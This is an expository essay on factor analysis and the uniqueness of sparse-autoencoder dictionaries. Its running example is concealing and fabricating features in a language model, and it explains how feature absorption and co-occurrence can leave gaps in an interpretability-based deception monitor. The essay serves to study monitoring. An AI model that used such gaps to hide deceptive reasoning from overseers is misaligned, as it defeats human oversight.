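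The most discussed failure appears in *Derivation of Theory by Means of Factor Analysis* (Armstrong, 1967). A fictional researcher called Tom Swift receives 63 solid metal boxes, seven for each of nine metals, and his staff measure 11 properties of each box. Five are basic: thickness, width, length, density and cost per pound. The other six, such as volume and weight, can be calculated from those five. Swift knows nothing about geometry or metallurgy and hopes factor analysis will find the basic properties.

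He uses principal components, keeps those that explain more variance than a single measure does, and rotates them while keeping them uncorrelated. The three resulting factors, which he names compactness, intensity and shortness, explain 90.7% of the variance. When he keeps four, the result is much closer to the truth. Thickness, width and length each get their own factor, but density and cost still share the fourth. He then adds nine properties of the metals, such as hardness and melting point, and gets five factors, which he calls impressiveness, cohesiveness, intensity, transference and length. They explain almost 90% of the variance, but only length is named after a basic property.

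Armstrong concluded that Swift had no way to judge his results without a theory stated beforehand. Preacher and MacCallum blame much of the failure on Swift's technique. He used principal components, which mix the variance that tests share with the variance peculiar to each one, and his rule for how many to keep is unreliable. He also forced the factors to be uncorrelated, although the boxes were generated to be at least as wide as they were thick and at least as long as they were wide. In a simulation of 10,000 such boxes, thickness and width correlated at 0.60.

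Swift's data no longer existed, so Preacher and MacCallum used a correlation matrix that Ledyard Tucker had reconstructed in 1970 by similar methods. Two standard checks indicated four factors. With common factor analysis and oblique rotation, thickness, width and length each had a loading above 1 (possible when factors correlate) on its own factor and loadings no larger than 0.12 in absolute value on the others. Density and cost still shared a factor, with loadings of 1.00 and 0.75. Adding a fifth factor didn't separate them and only produced weak loadings on volume, weight and two measures of area.

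Better technique thus recovered three of the five basic properties. It couldn't separate density from cost, because only one measure depended on cost and only two, weight and density itself, depended on density. A factor that affects only one measure isn't a common factor, since it contributes nothing to the correlations between measures. The denser metals also tended to cost more per pound, which made the two properties harder to distinguish. To separate them, Swift would have needed cheap dense metals, expensive light ones, and more measures that depended on cost alone.

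Armstrong gives another example of how the choice of objects can mislead. Volume and surface area correlated at 0.969 among the boxes, so Swift might have treated them as the same thing. A very thin box can have as much surface area as a cube and far less volume, but Swift had received few boxes like that.

A factor solution can be worthless even when its factors are easy to name. Armstrong and Soelberg (1968), in *On the Interpretation of Factor Analysis*, present an example whose factors seem meaningful but would have done poorly on any measure of reliability. Two-thirds of the 46 then-recent papers they surveyed reported no such measure.

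### A general factor without a general cause

In the box studies, the researchers knew that a few causes had produced the measurements. Godfrey Thomson, another British psychologist, showed in 1916 that a perfect general factor can arise without a general cause. In his model, the mind contains many small independent influences, which he called bonds, and each test draws on a random sample of them. He returned to factor theory at length in his textbook, *The Factorial Analysis of Human Ability* (1951).

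Suppose that there are N bonds, each with variance 1, and that test i adds up a fraction pᵢ of them. Its variance is pᵢN. Two tests share about pᵢpⱼN bonds, which is also their covariance, so their correlation is

pᵢpⱼN / √(pᵢN × pⱼN) = √pᵢ × √pⱼ

This has the same form as Spearman's λᵢλⱼ, with √pᵢ as the loading. The correlations satisfy his rule except for small chance deviations from the sampling of bonds.

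For example, suppose deceptive behaviour depends on 1,000 minor influences, such as fear of punishment, skill at keeping a straight face, and memory for what the other person already knows. Four measures each draw on a random half of them. Any two measures share about 250 influences and correlate at about 0.5. A single factor with loadings of 0.71 explains all six correlations, and a researcher would naturally call it "deception". Yet there is no single mechanism behind the factor. Only about 62 of the 1,000 influences affect all four measures, and removing any one of them would make almost no difference.

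Thomson's model shows that Spearman's rule can't distinguish one broad cause from many overlapping small ones. It doesn't show that intelligence, or deception, comes from many small causes. Rotation doesn't help here, because the only change it can make to a single factor is to flip its sign.

Stephen Jay Gould made a broader version of this complaint in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). He accused psychologists of reification, or treating an abstraction as a thing, saying they had computed g from a table of correlations and then spoken of it as an entity in the head. He also pointed out that Thurstone's rotation fits the data equally well without g, and concluded that g could not be a real thing that the mathematics had discovered.

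John B. Carroll, who had reanalysed more than 460 sets of ability data, replied in 1995 that Gould had misunderstood how factor analysts work. He argued that a factor is a hypothesis about a source of differences between people, which researchers can hold without assuming that it is an object in the brain. In his view, they can also test whether a general factor is needed to explain the data.

Gould was right that a computed factor isn't evidence of a single cause, and Thomson's bonds are a counterexample. Gould's point about rotation is weaker. The tests still correlate positively when Thurstone's axes replace g, and if the factors are allowed to correlate, the shared variance shows up as correlations between them. Carroll defended g as a pattern in the data that any theory of intelligence has to explain, but his reply doesn't rule out Thomson's explanation.

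### Stating the pattern in advance

Armstrong wanted researchers to say what they expected before they looked at the data. In confirmatory factor analysis, which Karl Jöreskog developed in the late 1960s, they do so by fixing certain loadings at zero, estimating the rest, and testing whether the restricted model fits. *An Integrated Framework for Assessing Interpretability in Exploratory Factor Analysis* (Bottazzi Schenone, Iannaccio and colleagues, 2026) describes this as turning interpretability from a goal of the exploration into a hypothesis that researchers can test against data.

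Suppose the psychologist states in advance that measures 1 and 2 load only on concealing, that measures 3 and 4 load only on fabricating, and that the two factors may correlate. The model has nine unknowns: four loadings, four variances for the remainders, and the correlation between the factors. The data supply ten numbers, namely four variances and six correlations. With one more number than unknowns, the model makes a prediction that can fail:

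r₁₃r₂₄ = r₁₄r₂₃

All four of these correlations are 0.32 in the example, so the model passes. If r₁₃ had been 0.45, the products would have been 0.14 and 0.10, and the model would have been wrong for any values of the unknowns. With a real sample, the test must also allow for chance differences. The stated zeros also let the psychologist estimate the variances of the remainders without knowing them beforehand.

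A rotation could never have failed in this way. But other models can pass the same test. The version with a general tendency behind concealing and fabricating does, because it implies exactly the same correlations. A researcher can also weaken the test by trying one set of zeros after another until something fits. The analysis is then exploratory again, and only new data can test the pattern.

### Competing definitions of interpretability

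Researchers who can't say in advance which loadings are zero still need a criterion for choosing a rotation, and recent work hasn't settled what that criterion should reward. Tuazon and colleagues cite a textbook's claim that the success of a factor analysis depends on a "WOW criterion", which is met when the investigator looks at the factors and finds that they make sense. Several groups have tried to replace this judgment with a numerical measure.

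For Bottazzi Schenone and colleagues, an interpretable solution explains a large share of the tests' variance and has sparse loadings. Their index is the geometric mean of the two:

I = √(share of variance explained × sparseness of the loadings)

Rotation doesn't change the share of variance explained, so the index ranks rotations of the same fit by sparseness alone. Sparseness is 1 for a factor that loads on a single test and 0 for one that loads equally on all of them. For the original deception correlations, their preferred version gives 0.61 to the two correlated factors and 0.56 to the varimax solution. It gives exactly 0 to the general factor and the contrast, although many readers would find "a general tendency to deceive" easy to interpret. Like Thurstone's conditions, the index excludes a general factor by definition.

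Liu, Wallin and colleagues, in *Rotation to Sparse Loadings Using Lp Losses and Related Inference Problems*, also equate interpretability with sparse loadings, but they ask when a rotation will find the true ones. Their method minimises the sum of |λⱼₖ|ᵖ over all loadings, where p is at most 1 and the factors may correlate. They prove that, under stated conditions, including that the true loadings are sparse, the result converges on those loadings as the sample grows. Liu (2025), in *Towards more interpretable factor analysis*, relaxes the sparsity requirement to allow a small proportion of tests that depend on several factors. Such theorems are more useful than a bare preference for zeros because they give the conditions under which that preference leads to the true loadings. Rohe and Zeng's defence of varimax as statistical inference similarly relies on assumptions about how the factors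 are distributed.

Different measures of sparseness can lead to different rotations. If the factors must stay uncorrelated, the absolute loadings of the deception measures sum to 4.00 in the varimax solution. They sum to 3.88 both in the solution that treats fabricating as concealing plus something extra and in the one that treats concealing as fabricating plus something extra. Minimising this sum would therefore rule out the varimax solution but leave the other two tied, and those two differ on which behaviour is more basic.

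Tuazon and colleagues drop simple structure and start from the wording of the questions instead. In their priorimax method, a language-processing program scores how similar each pair of questions is in meaning. The method then looks for the rotation in which questions with similar meanings have similar patterns of loadings. Because it uses only the loadings, it avoids the separate problem of indeterminate factor scores. This approach makes sense if the meaning of a question shapes how people respond. But once meaning has helped to choose the factors, a match between the factors and the questions' meanings is no longer independent evidence for the factors.

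The German psychologist Suitbert Ertel went furthest in rejecting simple structure. In *Factor Analysis*, Ertel (2013) calls it a mistake from the start, since most behaviour has several causes and a method designed to find one factor per test will hide them. His varimin rotation spreads each test across the factors. For the original deception measures, it would choose the general factor and the contrast, the solution that varimax ranks last. He interprets factors by comparing tests whose loadings differ on only one factor. The concealing and fabricating measures differ only on the contrast, so whatever distinguishes the two behaviours gives the contrast its meaning. Ertel's objection is reasonable where behaviour really is complex. But as with varimax, the fit to the correlations can't show that varimin uses the right criterion.

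### When simple structure finds real causes

Simple structure recovered real properties in the studies of boxes and balls, which is hard to explain if rotation is just a matter of taste. It works when each cause has several measures that depend on it and not on the others, when the causes vary separately enough among the people or objects studied, and when the factor model is roughly right.

Tucker and colleagues examined these limits with 54 simulated correlation matrices. Each described 20 tests with three or seven major factors, and many also included a large number of minor influences on the scores. The analyses recovered the major factors better when there were fewer of them, when they accounted for more of the variance, and when the simulation stayed closer to the standard factor model. The selection of tests also had a strong effect. The make-up of each test was set at random, so some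 factors were much better represented than others. In one set of tests, the squared loadings assigned by the design added up to 7.52 for the best-represented factor and 1.16 for the worst.

Tucker and colleagues could check their results because they had built the factors into their data. A psychologist studying deception can't do this, and a clean table of loadings doesn't show which factors are real. If every measure reflected either a general willingness to mislead or a preference between concealing and fabricating, rotating to simple structure would produce those two factors just as cleanly as it produces concealing and fabricating from the measures used here. To find out whether concealing and fabricating have separate causes, the psychologist needs evidence from outside the correlations, of the kind psychologists later called construct validation. For example, the psychologist could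 make concealment harder by requiring people to hand over their records, and see whether they also invent fewer alibis.

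## When does sparsity leave only one possible dictionary?

Thurstone believed that a clear enough simple structure would be unique, but he couldn't prove it. Rohe and Zeng recount that in 1947 he called his five criteria "probably" sufficient and wrote that the exact conditions for uniqueness still needed investigation. Mathematicians have since proved several theorems of the kind he wanted. Under each theorem, if a certain kind of process produced the data, only one set of directions is possible, apart from changes of order, sign and scale. The earliest theorems apply to ordinary factors, and later ones apply to dictionaries like those of a sparse autoencoder.

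### Independent factors

Independent component analysis, a method from signal processing, uses the factor model without the remainders, x = Λf. It assumes that the factors are independent, whereas classical factor analysis assumes only that they are uncorrelated. Pierre Comon's *Independent component analysis, A new concept?* (1994) describes the method as a search for the linear transformation that makes the components as independent as possible. *An introduction to independent component analysis*, by De Lathauwer, De Moor and Vandewalle, explains that requiring independence removes the rotational freedom of principal component analysis.

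Comon proved that the loadings and the factors are identifiable if at most one factor is normally distributed, there are no more factors than measures, and different factor scores give different measurements.

The correlations already determine everything except a rotation, so the proof only has to exclude rotations. It can use a theorem that Georges Darmois and Viktor Skitovich proved in the early 1950s: if two weighted sums of independent variables are themselves independent, any variable that appears in both sums must be normal. Suppose that a psychologist rotates the concealing and fabricating factors, f₁ and f₂, into

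g₁ = af₁ + bf₂ and g₂ = −bf₁ + af₂

where neither a nor b is zero. Both factors appear in both sums, so g₁ and g₂ can be independent only if f₁ and f₂ are both normal. If even one of them isn't, the rotation creates a dependence that a large enough sample will reveal. The same argument shows what goes wrong with two normal factors among ten. The method finds the other eight, but the two normal ones can still rotate in their own plane.

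The theorem doesn't need sparsity. Factors spread evenly between −1 and 1 would work as well as factors that are nearly always zero. But the measures must be weighted sums of the factors. Squires and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* that if the measures can depend on the factors in any way at all, independence does almost nothing to identify the factors, because many nonlinear transformations turn independent variables into other independent variables.

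### Varimax as statistical inference

Comon's theorem guarantees that there is one correct set of factors, and Rohe and Zeng showed that varimax can find it. They assume that each person's factor scores are independent of one another and of everyone else's, and that each factor has variance 1 and kurtosis above 3. With unlimited data, applying varimax to the principal components then returns the true factors, apart from order and sign.

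The reason is a short calculation. On principal components scaled to variance 1, maximising varimax means maximising the total kurtosis. Let κⱼ be the kurtosis of factor j. A rotated factor g = r₁f₁ + … + rₘfₘ has

kurtosis of g = 3 + r₁⁴(κ₁ − 3) + … + rₘ⁴(κₘ − 3)

Each original factor spreads its weight over the rotated ones, and the squares of those weights add up to 1. The fourth powers of the weights therefore add up to 1 if all the weight goes to a single rotated factor, and to less than 1 otherwise. Since every κⱼ − 3 is positive, any mixing lowers the total kurtosis. This is why the 45-degree rotation of the concealing and fabricating factors lowered their kurtosis from 10 to 3 + 2 × ¼ × 7 = 6.5.

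Varimax fails if the kurtosis is below 3. Suppose that each factor is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so that κ is 1. A 45-degree rotation raises the kurtosis to 3 − 2 × ¼ × 2 = 2, so varimax chooses the sum and difference of the factors instead of the factors themselves. Comon's theorem still holds, and a method that minimized the total kurtosis would recover the factors.

Varimax acts here on the factor scores, which correspond to a dictionary's codes, so the result is more relevant to sparse autoencoders than Thurstone's argument about loadings. Rohe and Zeng prove that the loadings can be recovered too if they behave like independent draws from a distribution with a kurtosis above 3.

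In a scatter plot, two independent normal factors form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle, while two sparse factors form a cross of two streaks, because usually at most one factor is active. Thurstone looked for such streaks in his diagrams and distrusted solutions without them. Rohe and Zeng found them in a table recording which of 102,660 words appear in each of 300,000 *New York Times* articles. The streaks ran at an angle to the principal component axes, and varimax rotated them onto the axes.

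The theorem assumes unlimited data and a fixed number of factors, but in large datasets the number of factors often grows with the sample. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (Han and Zhang, 2022) gives conditions on the sample size, the number of factors and the kurtosis under which varimax works or fails in that setting.

Researchers can rely on zeros in the loadings instead of assuming anything about the factors' distribution, but the zeros often aren't enough. Sturma counted 562 patterns of zeros, with at most seven measures and three factors, that would exclude every rotation if the variances of the remainders were known. The correlations determine the loadings, apart from their signs, for only 174 of these patterns. For the other 388, the correlations don't determine the remainders' variances.

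### More directions than dimensions

Neither Comon's theorem nor Rohe and Zeng's applies to a dictionary with several times more latents than the activation vector has entries. Then x = Dz has infinitely many solutions for z, even if we know D exactly. Limiting z to k non-zero entries can reduce these to one.

Whether it does so depends on the spark of D, which is the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent. Columns are linearly dependent if some weighted sum of them, with at least one non-zero weight, equals zero. Suppose that two codes z and z′, each with at most k non-zero entries, give the same activation vector. Then

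D(z − z′) = 0

and z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero entries. If the codes differ, then 2k or fewer columns are dependent. A spark greater than 2k makes this impossible, so every vector has at most one k-sparse code. The condition is also necessary. If 2k or fewer columns are dependent, we can move half of them to the other side of the equation and get two different k-sparse codes for the same vector.

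For example, let the concealing direction in a plane be (1, 0), the fabricating direction (0, 1) and the bluffing direction (0.71, 0.71). No two are parallel, but any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark is 3.

If only one feature can be active, 2k is 2 and the codes are unique, so the vector (2, 0) can only mean concealing with strength 2. If two features can be active, 2k is 4 and the codes are no longer unique. The vector (2, 1) can then mean concealing with strength 2 and fabricating with strength 1, or concealing with strength 1 and bluffing with strength 1.41, so someone who reads the code can't tell whether the model is fabricating anything. The L1 penalty is lower for the second code, whose entries add up to 2.41 instead of 3, but that isn't evidence that the model combined the features in that way.

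Both of these codes are non-negative, so the usual encoder could produce either. Ruling out negative entries does help for some arrangements of arrows. In Shi and colleagues' example of three arrows 120 degrees apart, every vector lies along one arrow or between two neighbouring ones, and positive amounts of any other pair never add up to it.

In n dimensions, any n + 1 columns are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most n + 1 and k can be at most n/2. Randomly chosen directions reach this maximum, so the condition looks easy to meet. With 4,096 dimensions, it would allow 2,048 active features, while TopK autoencoders commonly use 32 to 150.

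But the spark only distinguishes between dependent and independent columns, and nearly dependent ones cause almost as much trouble. Two directions one degree apart are independent, yet replacing one by the other changes the activation vector by less than 2%. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, use a stricter condition called lower restricted isometry. It requires that

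‖Dv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for every v with at most 2k non-zero entries, where γ is a fixed positive number. If two k-sparse codes produce vectors that differ by an amount e, the codes can then differ by at most e/γ. For the two directions one degree apart, γ is at most about 0.012, so a small error in the vector could produce an error in the code 80 times as large.

Many dictionaries still pass this stricter test. Random directions usually pass if n is at least a constant times k log(m/k), where m is the number of latents. The required n grows only logarithmically with m, so there can be far more latents than dimensions.

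### Recovering the dictionary itself

A large spark makes the codes unique for a known dictionary. A sparse autoencoder also has to learn the dictionary, so many more combinations of dictionary and codes could explain the same data.

In the example with three directions, whether the data determine the dictionary depends on how many features can be active at once. If only one can be active, the activation vectors lie on three lines through the origin. Any three-column dictionary that rebuilds these vectors using one column at a time must have a column on each line, so it is the same dictionary. If two features can be active, the vectors fill the plane. Three columns 120 degrees apart can then rebuild every vector from non-negative amounts of two columns, and they still can after any rotation, so the data don't determine the directions.

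Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*, gave general conditions for uniqueness. Hillar and Sommer (2011) list them in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*:

1. The dictionary has a spark greater than 2k.
2. Every code has exactly k non-zero entries.
3. Every possible set of k latents is active together in at least k + 1 examples.
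4. Any k + 1 examples with the same active latents span all k dimensions available to them.
5. Any k + 1 examples whose active latents are not all the same span k + 1 dimensions.

The last two conditions exclude coincidences, such as examples that all have the same ratio between two strengths. Any other dictionary that reconstructs the data exactly and meets the same conditions must have the same columns and codes, apart from order and scale.

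A weakness of this result is that the rival dictionary must meet the conditions too, and we can't control which dictionary a training program finds. Hillar and Sommer removed this requirement. Their theorems require the original dictionary to have a spark greater than 2k and the data to have enough variety, but the rival only has to reconstruct every example with at most k of its own latents and have no more latents than the original.

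Their proof generalises the argument about lines. Suppose two features are active at a time in a space of at least four dimensions. All vectors that combine concealing with fabricating lie in one plane, and those that combine concealing with bluffing lie in another. The two planes meet in a single line, the concealing direction. A rival dictionary has a finite number of planes, one for each pair of its columns. Given enough examples from the concealing-and-fabricating plane, two that point in different directions must lie in the same rival plane. Two such vectors determine a plane, so that rival plane is the original one. The same argument applies to the other planes, so the rival dictionary has the same planes as the original, and they meet in the same lines.

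With randomly drawn strengths, k + 1 examples of each possible set of active latents are enough. For 1,000 latents with two active at a time, that is about 1.5 million examples. For 16,384 latents with 32 active, it is about 10¹⁰¹, far more than anyone could collect. Smaller samples may also be enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Hillar and Sommer also describe an experiment in which compressing images changed the dictionary's directions but left the codes nearly intact. Researchers used a random matrix to compress 16-by-16-pixel patches of natural photographs to half their size, then trained a dictionary on the compressed patches. The dictionary looked like noise, but when the researchers matched its codes with the original patches, they recovered the striped, edge-like patterns that sparse coding finds in uncompressed images.

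These theorems assume exact reconstruction and a strict limit on k, and an L1 penalty guarantees neither. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derives conditions that every dictionary with the lowest L1 loss must satisfy. Independent sparse features satisfy them, but a feature violates them if it is active only when another feature is active.

### Rivals of a different size

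The classical theorems compare dictionaries that have the same number of latents and the same limit on how many can be active at once. This is a serious restriction in practice because nobody knows how many features a language model has. A researcher who trains a dictionary of 16,384 latents chose that number mostly for convenience.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg removed much of this restriction. They assume that every activation vector is exactly x = Dz, where D has m columns of length one and meets the lower restricted isometry condition, and z has at most k non-zero entries, all positive. They also assume that the features in z, which they call atomic, are *rich*, meaning that every set of k features is active together on some inputs, with strengths so varied that no finite list of fixed relationships, such as "concealing is twice as strong as fabricating", covers them all.

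Now take a rival dictionary that also reconstructs every vector exactly, with m′ latents of which at most k′ are active. It must have non-negative codes and meet its own version of the restricted isometry condition. Peng and colleagues call it *efficient* if at least one of the following holds:

- m′ = m and k′ = k
- k′ is less than k, whatever the size of the dictionary
- m′ is less than m, and k′ is less than 2k

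They prove in their Theorem 1 that any efficient rival is the original dictionary with its latents reordered. No exact dictionary uses fewer than k latents per vector, and a smaller exact dictionary needs at least 2k for some vectors.

They illustrate this with vocabulary. Someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk could save effort by inventing the word "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree standing alone, that person would need another word for the missing sidewalk, and would end up with as many words as before and longer descriptions.

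The proof has three steps.

1. Take any k features. Because they are rich, their combinations fill a k-dimensional space. The rival has a finite number of sets of k′ latents, and a finite number of smaller subspaces can't cover that space. One set of k′ latents must therefore span all of it, so k′ is at least k.
2. If the two dictionaries have the same size and the same k, each space spanned by k features is also spanned by k of the rival's latents. Two sets of features that share only concealing give two spaces that meet along the concealing direction, so the rival must have a latent there. Columns of length one and non-negative codes settle the scale and the sign.
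3. If k′ is less than 2k, draw a link from each feature to every rival latent needed to rebuild its direction. Any group of up to 2k features has links to at least as many latents, because the features' directions are independent. Any group of up to k features has links to fewer than 2k latents, because one set of k′ latents spans them all. Peng and colleagues prove that, under these two conditions, we can pair every feature with a latent of its own. The rival therefore can't be smaller.

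The researchers proved more limited versions of the theorems. AI then produced the proofs of the final versions, and the proof checker Lean has verified the results.

If a rival leaves out a sizeable share of the latents, the penalty can be much higher than 2k. Peng and colleagues show that for almost every choice of directions in n dimensions, a rival that still has more latents than dimensions must satisfy

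k′ ≥ 1 + (n − 1)(m − m′)/m

With 4,096 dimensions, leaving out a tenth of the latents would force the rival to use at least 411 of them on some vectors.

Richness also removes the advantage of the rival dictionary discussed earlier, in which a third latent halfway between concealing and fabricating lowered the loss. That latent saves an entry when the two features are equally strong. If their ratio varies freely, a finite number of extra latents can cover only finitely many ratios, so k stays the same.

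The theorem doesn't rule out other dictionaries that are slightly less sparse. If the concealing and fabricating directions are 62 degrees apart, we could keep the concealing latent and replace the fabricating latent with one for the part of the fabricating direction that is perpendicular to concealing. Fabricating with strength 1 would then be represented as concealing with strength 0.47 plus 0.88 of the new direction. The new dictionary has the same size, reconstructs every vector exactly and needs no negative entries. It needs one more active latent on some of the vectors where the model fabricates without concealing, so k′ is k + 1 and the theorem doesn't exclude it. A monitor that used its concealing latent would raise an alarm whenever the model fabricated. The theorem guarantees a unique sparsest dictionary of the right size, but a training program has to distinguish 32 active latents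 from 33 to benefit from it.

The theorem also doesn't establish that atomic features exist, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. They add that one could take such a strong conclusion as evidence against the assumption behind it. They also derive predictions about trained dictionaries, which makes the assumption testable.

### What the guarantees have in common

Squires and Ravikumar prove a general theorem from which several of these results follow. They divide the assumptions into those about the codes and those about the mixing, which is the process that turns codes into activation vectors. Any rival explanation of the same data corresponds to a transformation that replaces the original codes with new ones. It has to pass two tests:

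1. The new codes must still satisfy the assumptions about codes.
2. The mixing, once adjusted to compensate, must still satisfy the assumptions about mixing.

Only transformations that pass both tests are consistent with the data. To prove that a dictionary is unique, it is therefore enough to show that only reordering and rescaling pass them.

| Assumptions about the codes | Assumptions about the mixing | Changes that remain possible |
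|---|---|---|
| Independent, variance 1, all normal | Linear and one-to-one | Every rotation |
| Independent, variance 1, at most one normal | Linear and one-to-one | Reordering and sign flips |
| At most k non-zero entries | Linear, spark greater than 2k | Reordering and rescaling |

The theorem describes what we could determine with unlimited data. It requires the codes to cover the full range that the assumptions allow, which in the last row includes every combination of k latents. It can also allow for random noise if we know the noise's distribution.

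The guarantee in each row requires both kinds of assumption. Sparse codes alone aren't enough, as the example of three directions in a plane showed. Squires and Ravikumar note that the usual model behind sparse autoencoders leaves out the spark condition, so the guarantee doesn't automatically apply to a trained autoencoder, although researchers can check its dictionary afterwards.

Computing the spark exactly would mean searching an enormous number of sets of columns. A faster test uses μ, the largest absolute cosine between any two columns. The spark is at least 1 + 1/μ, but this bound is very conservative. When no absolute cosine exceeds 0.1, it guarantees a spark of at least 11, which is enough for only five active latents.

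### Why activations might be sums of features

The dictionary theorems all assume that activation vectors are sums of feature directions, but a neural network could in principle store the same information in a form that no dictionary could separate. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) examines when training prevents this.

In their model, underlying variables z determine an input through an unknown nonlinear process. A network turns the input into m activations, h(z), and a final linear step converts these into probabilities for a set of labels. The true probabilities have a similar form, so the log of the ratio of any two labels' probabilities is a weighted sum of the variables. Let n′ be the number of independent weighted sums of z that the labels depend on.

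If m is at least n′, a network with the lowest possible loss predicts the true probabilities exactly. For any two labels a and b, its log-ratio must then equal the true one:

(uₐ − u_b) · h(z) = (wₐ − w_b) · z

Here uₐ and u_b are the network's final weights, and wₐ and w_b are the true ones. The right-hand side is linear in z, so the part of h(z) that affects the final step's output must be linear in z too. The activations therefore have the form Az + ν(z), where ν(z) is a remainder that doesn't affect that output and can depend on z in any way.

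If m is less than n′, the network can't match the true probabilities, and Zhou and Klindt prove that the best activations are then generally nonlinear. They checked this with n′ = 8 and networks of 2 to 10 activations. A nonlinear network always did better than a linear one when there were fewer than 8 activations, and both came close to a perfect score with 8 or more.

Linearity alone recovers only mixtures of the underlying variables. To separate them, Zhou and Klindt also assume that at most k variables are non-zero at once and that the labels depend on them through a weight matrix with a spark greater than 2k. The network's own matrix A then has the same spark, so its activations determine every variable, even when there are more variables than activations.

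In simulations with known variables, a method that learned the dictionary without labels recovered the variables only imperfectly. Its latents had an average correlation of about 0.86 with the true variables when one variable was active at a time, and the correlation fell as more became active. The theorem's conditions held throughout, so the shortfall came from the learning method.

A language model also predicts a label, the next token, so the result gives a reason to expect linear features in it. But the result applies only to the activations that feed the final linear step, whereas Templeton and colleagues trained their autoencoders on a middle layer. It also applies only to variables that affect the predictions. If a model represented an intention to deceive that had no effect on its next token, that representation could be in ν(z) and would not have to be a direction.

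Zhou and Klindt think the biggest gap in their theory is whether a true sparse process exists at all. They suggest this may be a philosophical question that no amount of data could settle. Peng and colleagues treat it as a scientific hypothesis, which is more useful because the assumptions about sparsity, variety and spark have consequences that researchers can look for in real activations.

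## Do language-model activations and trained autoencoders meet those conditions?

The uniqueness theorems assume that features vary separately, that the sparsity setting matches the data, and that training finds the best solution. Researchers can't directly check whether a language model's features vary separately. Instead, they build artificial data that break one assumption, see what an autoencoder learns from them, and look for the same effects in autoencoders trained on real activations.

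### Features that occur together

Suppose again that the directions for concealing and fabricating are perpendicular, that each has strength 1 when active, and that both are active on a share q of the tokens where at least one is. If q is above 41%, the L1 penalty is lower for a pair of latents rotated 45 degrees from these directions than for a pair aligned with them.

That comparison allows negative entries in the code. An encoder that outputs only zeros and positive numbers needs a third latent to use the rotated axes, because fabricating alone requires a negative amount of the contrast. With a third latent, though, it is cheaper to add the halfway latent to the two true ones. The average cost is then

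(1 − q) × 1 + q × 1.41 = 1 + 0.41q

At q = 0.2, this gives 1.08, compared with 1 + q = 1.20 for the true latents alone and 1.41 for the rotated axes. The true directions stay in the dictionary, but a monitor that uses them can still fail, because only the halfway latent is active when the model conceals and fabricates at once.

An L1 penalty favors the halfway latent even when the strengths differ, unlike a limit on the number of active latents. If concealing has strength 3 and fabricating has strength 1, the code can use 1.41 of the halfway latent and 2 of the concealing latent, leaving the fabricating latent inactive. This lowers the penalty from 4 to 3.41.

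How much this matters for deception depends on what appears alongside deception in the training text. A lie in a novel usually comes with dialogue, a motive and a narrator who tells the reader it is a lie. Fraud in a news report comes with money and courts. An undetected lie looks like an honest statement, so a model probably learns about deception mostly from lies that someone has exposed or invented. Researchers would have to measure q for each pair of features, but they can't observe the features' true strengths.

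For many pairs, q is probably small because one feature is much more common than the other. If 90% of lies occur in dialogue and dialogue is 50 times as common as lying, q is only about 2%, far below the 41% threshold. But lying rarely occurs without dialogue in this example, and that one-sided dependence causes a different problem.

### Features that imply other features

Suppose that a₁ is the model's direction for deception in general and a₂ is the direction for whatever is specific to fabricating. Their strengths are z₁ and z₂, and the second feature never occurs without the first. For any number λ,

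z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = (z₁ + λz₂)a₁ + z₂(a₂ − λa₁)

because the terms in λ cancel. The right-hand side describes a rival dictionary with a₂ − λa₁ in place of a₂. If λ is positive, the rival always has as many active latents as the original. When z₂ is zero, the two codes are the same, and when z₂ is positive, z₁ is positive too, so both codes have two entries. A limit on active latents therefore can't distinguish between infinitely many dictionaries. If fabricating sometimes occurred alone, the rival would need two entries where the original needs one. The richness assumption in Peng and colleagues' theorem guarantees such cases, and a strict hierarchy rules them out.

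The L1 penalty is lower for the wrong dictionary. The table shows the penalty for a token that activates both features with strength 1, when a₁ and a₂ are perpendicular and every column has length 1.

| λ | Entry for the deception latent | Direction of the fabricating latent | L1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | a₂ − a₁ | 3.41 |
| 0 (true features) | 1 | a₂ | 2.00 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | a₂ + 0.5a₁ | 1.62 |
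| −1 | 0 | a₂ + a₁ | 1.41 |

The penalty keeps falling until λ reaches −1, where the deception latent is no longer active when the model fabricates. Going past −1 would require a negative entry. The last row also needs only one active latent, so a TopK design can benefit too. In this result, called absorption, the fabricating latent now includes the general direction, and the latent that researchers would label "deception" is active only for other kinds of deception.

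*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) produced this effect in artificial data with four perpendicular features in a 50-dimensional space. One feature was active on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features were independent, an autoencoder with four latents recovered all of them. When one of the rare features occurred only alongside the common one, still on 5% of inputs, the common feature's latent stopped responding whenever the rare feature was present, and the rare feature's latent pointed along the sum of the two directions. The autoencoder still recovered the other two features perfectly.

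The example of "short" comes from their tests on language models, which used spelling because researchers know the correct answer for every token. In an autoencoder for Google's Gemma-2-2B, the main latent for words starting with S had an F1 score of 0.81. This score accounts for both false alarms and misses, and a perfect detector scores 1. The main latent did not activate on "short", although a linear probe could read the word's first letter. A latent for that specific word activated instead. Its direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it was active about five times as strongly. It therefore added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

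Chanin and colleagues then deleted the "short" latent's contribution, which greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. When they first removed the probe direction from that latent, deleting what remained had no significant effect. So the model was using first-letter information that the autoencoder had stored in the "short" latent. Absorption occurred in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds for Gemma and their own for Llama and Qwen models. It was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably undercounts absorption because it includes only cases where the main latents are completely inactive and one other latent has by far the largest effect.

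They give detecting deceptive behaviour as a use where such gaps matter, because a monitor needs to catch every case. The spelling results don't show how often a deception latent would have gaps, but the categories are nested in the same way, since every fabricated alibi is a deception just as every occurrence of "short" starts with S.

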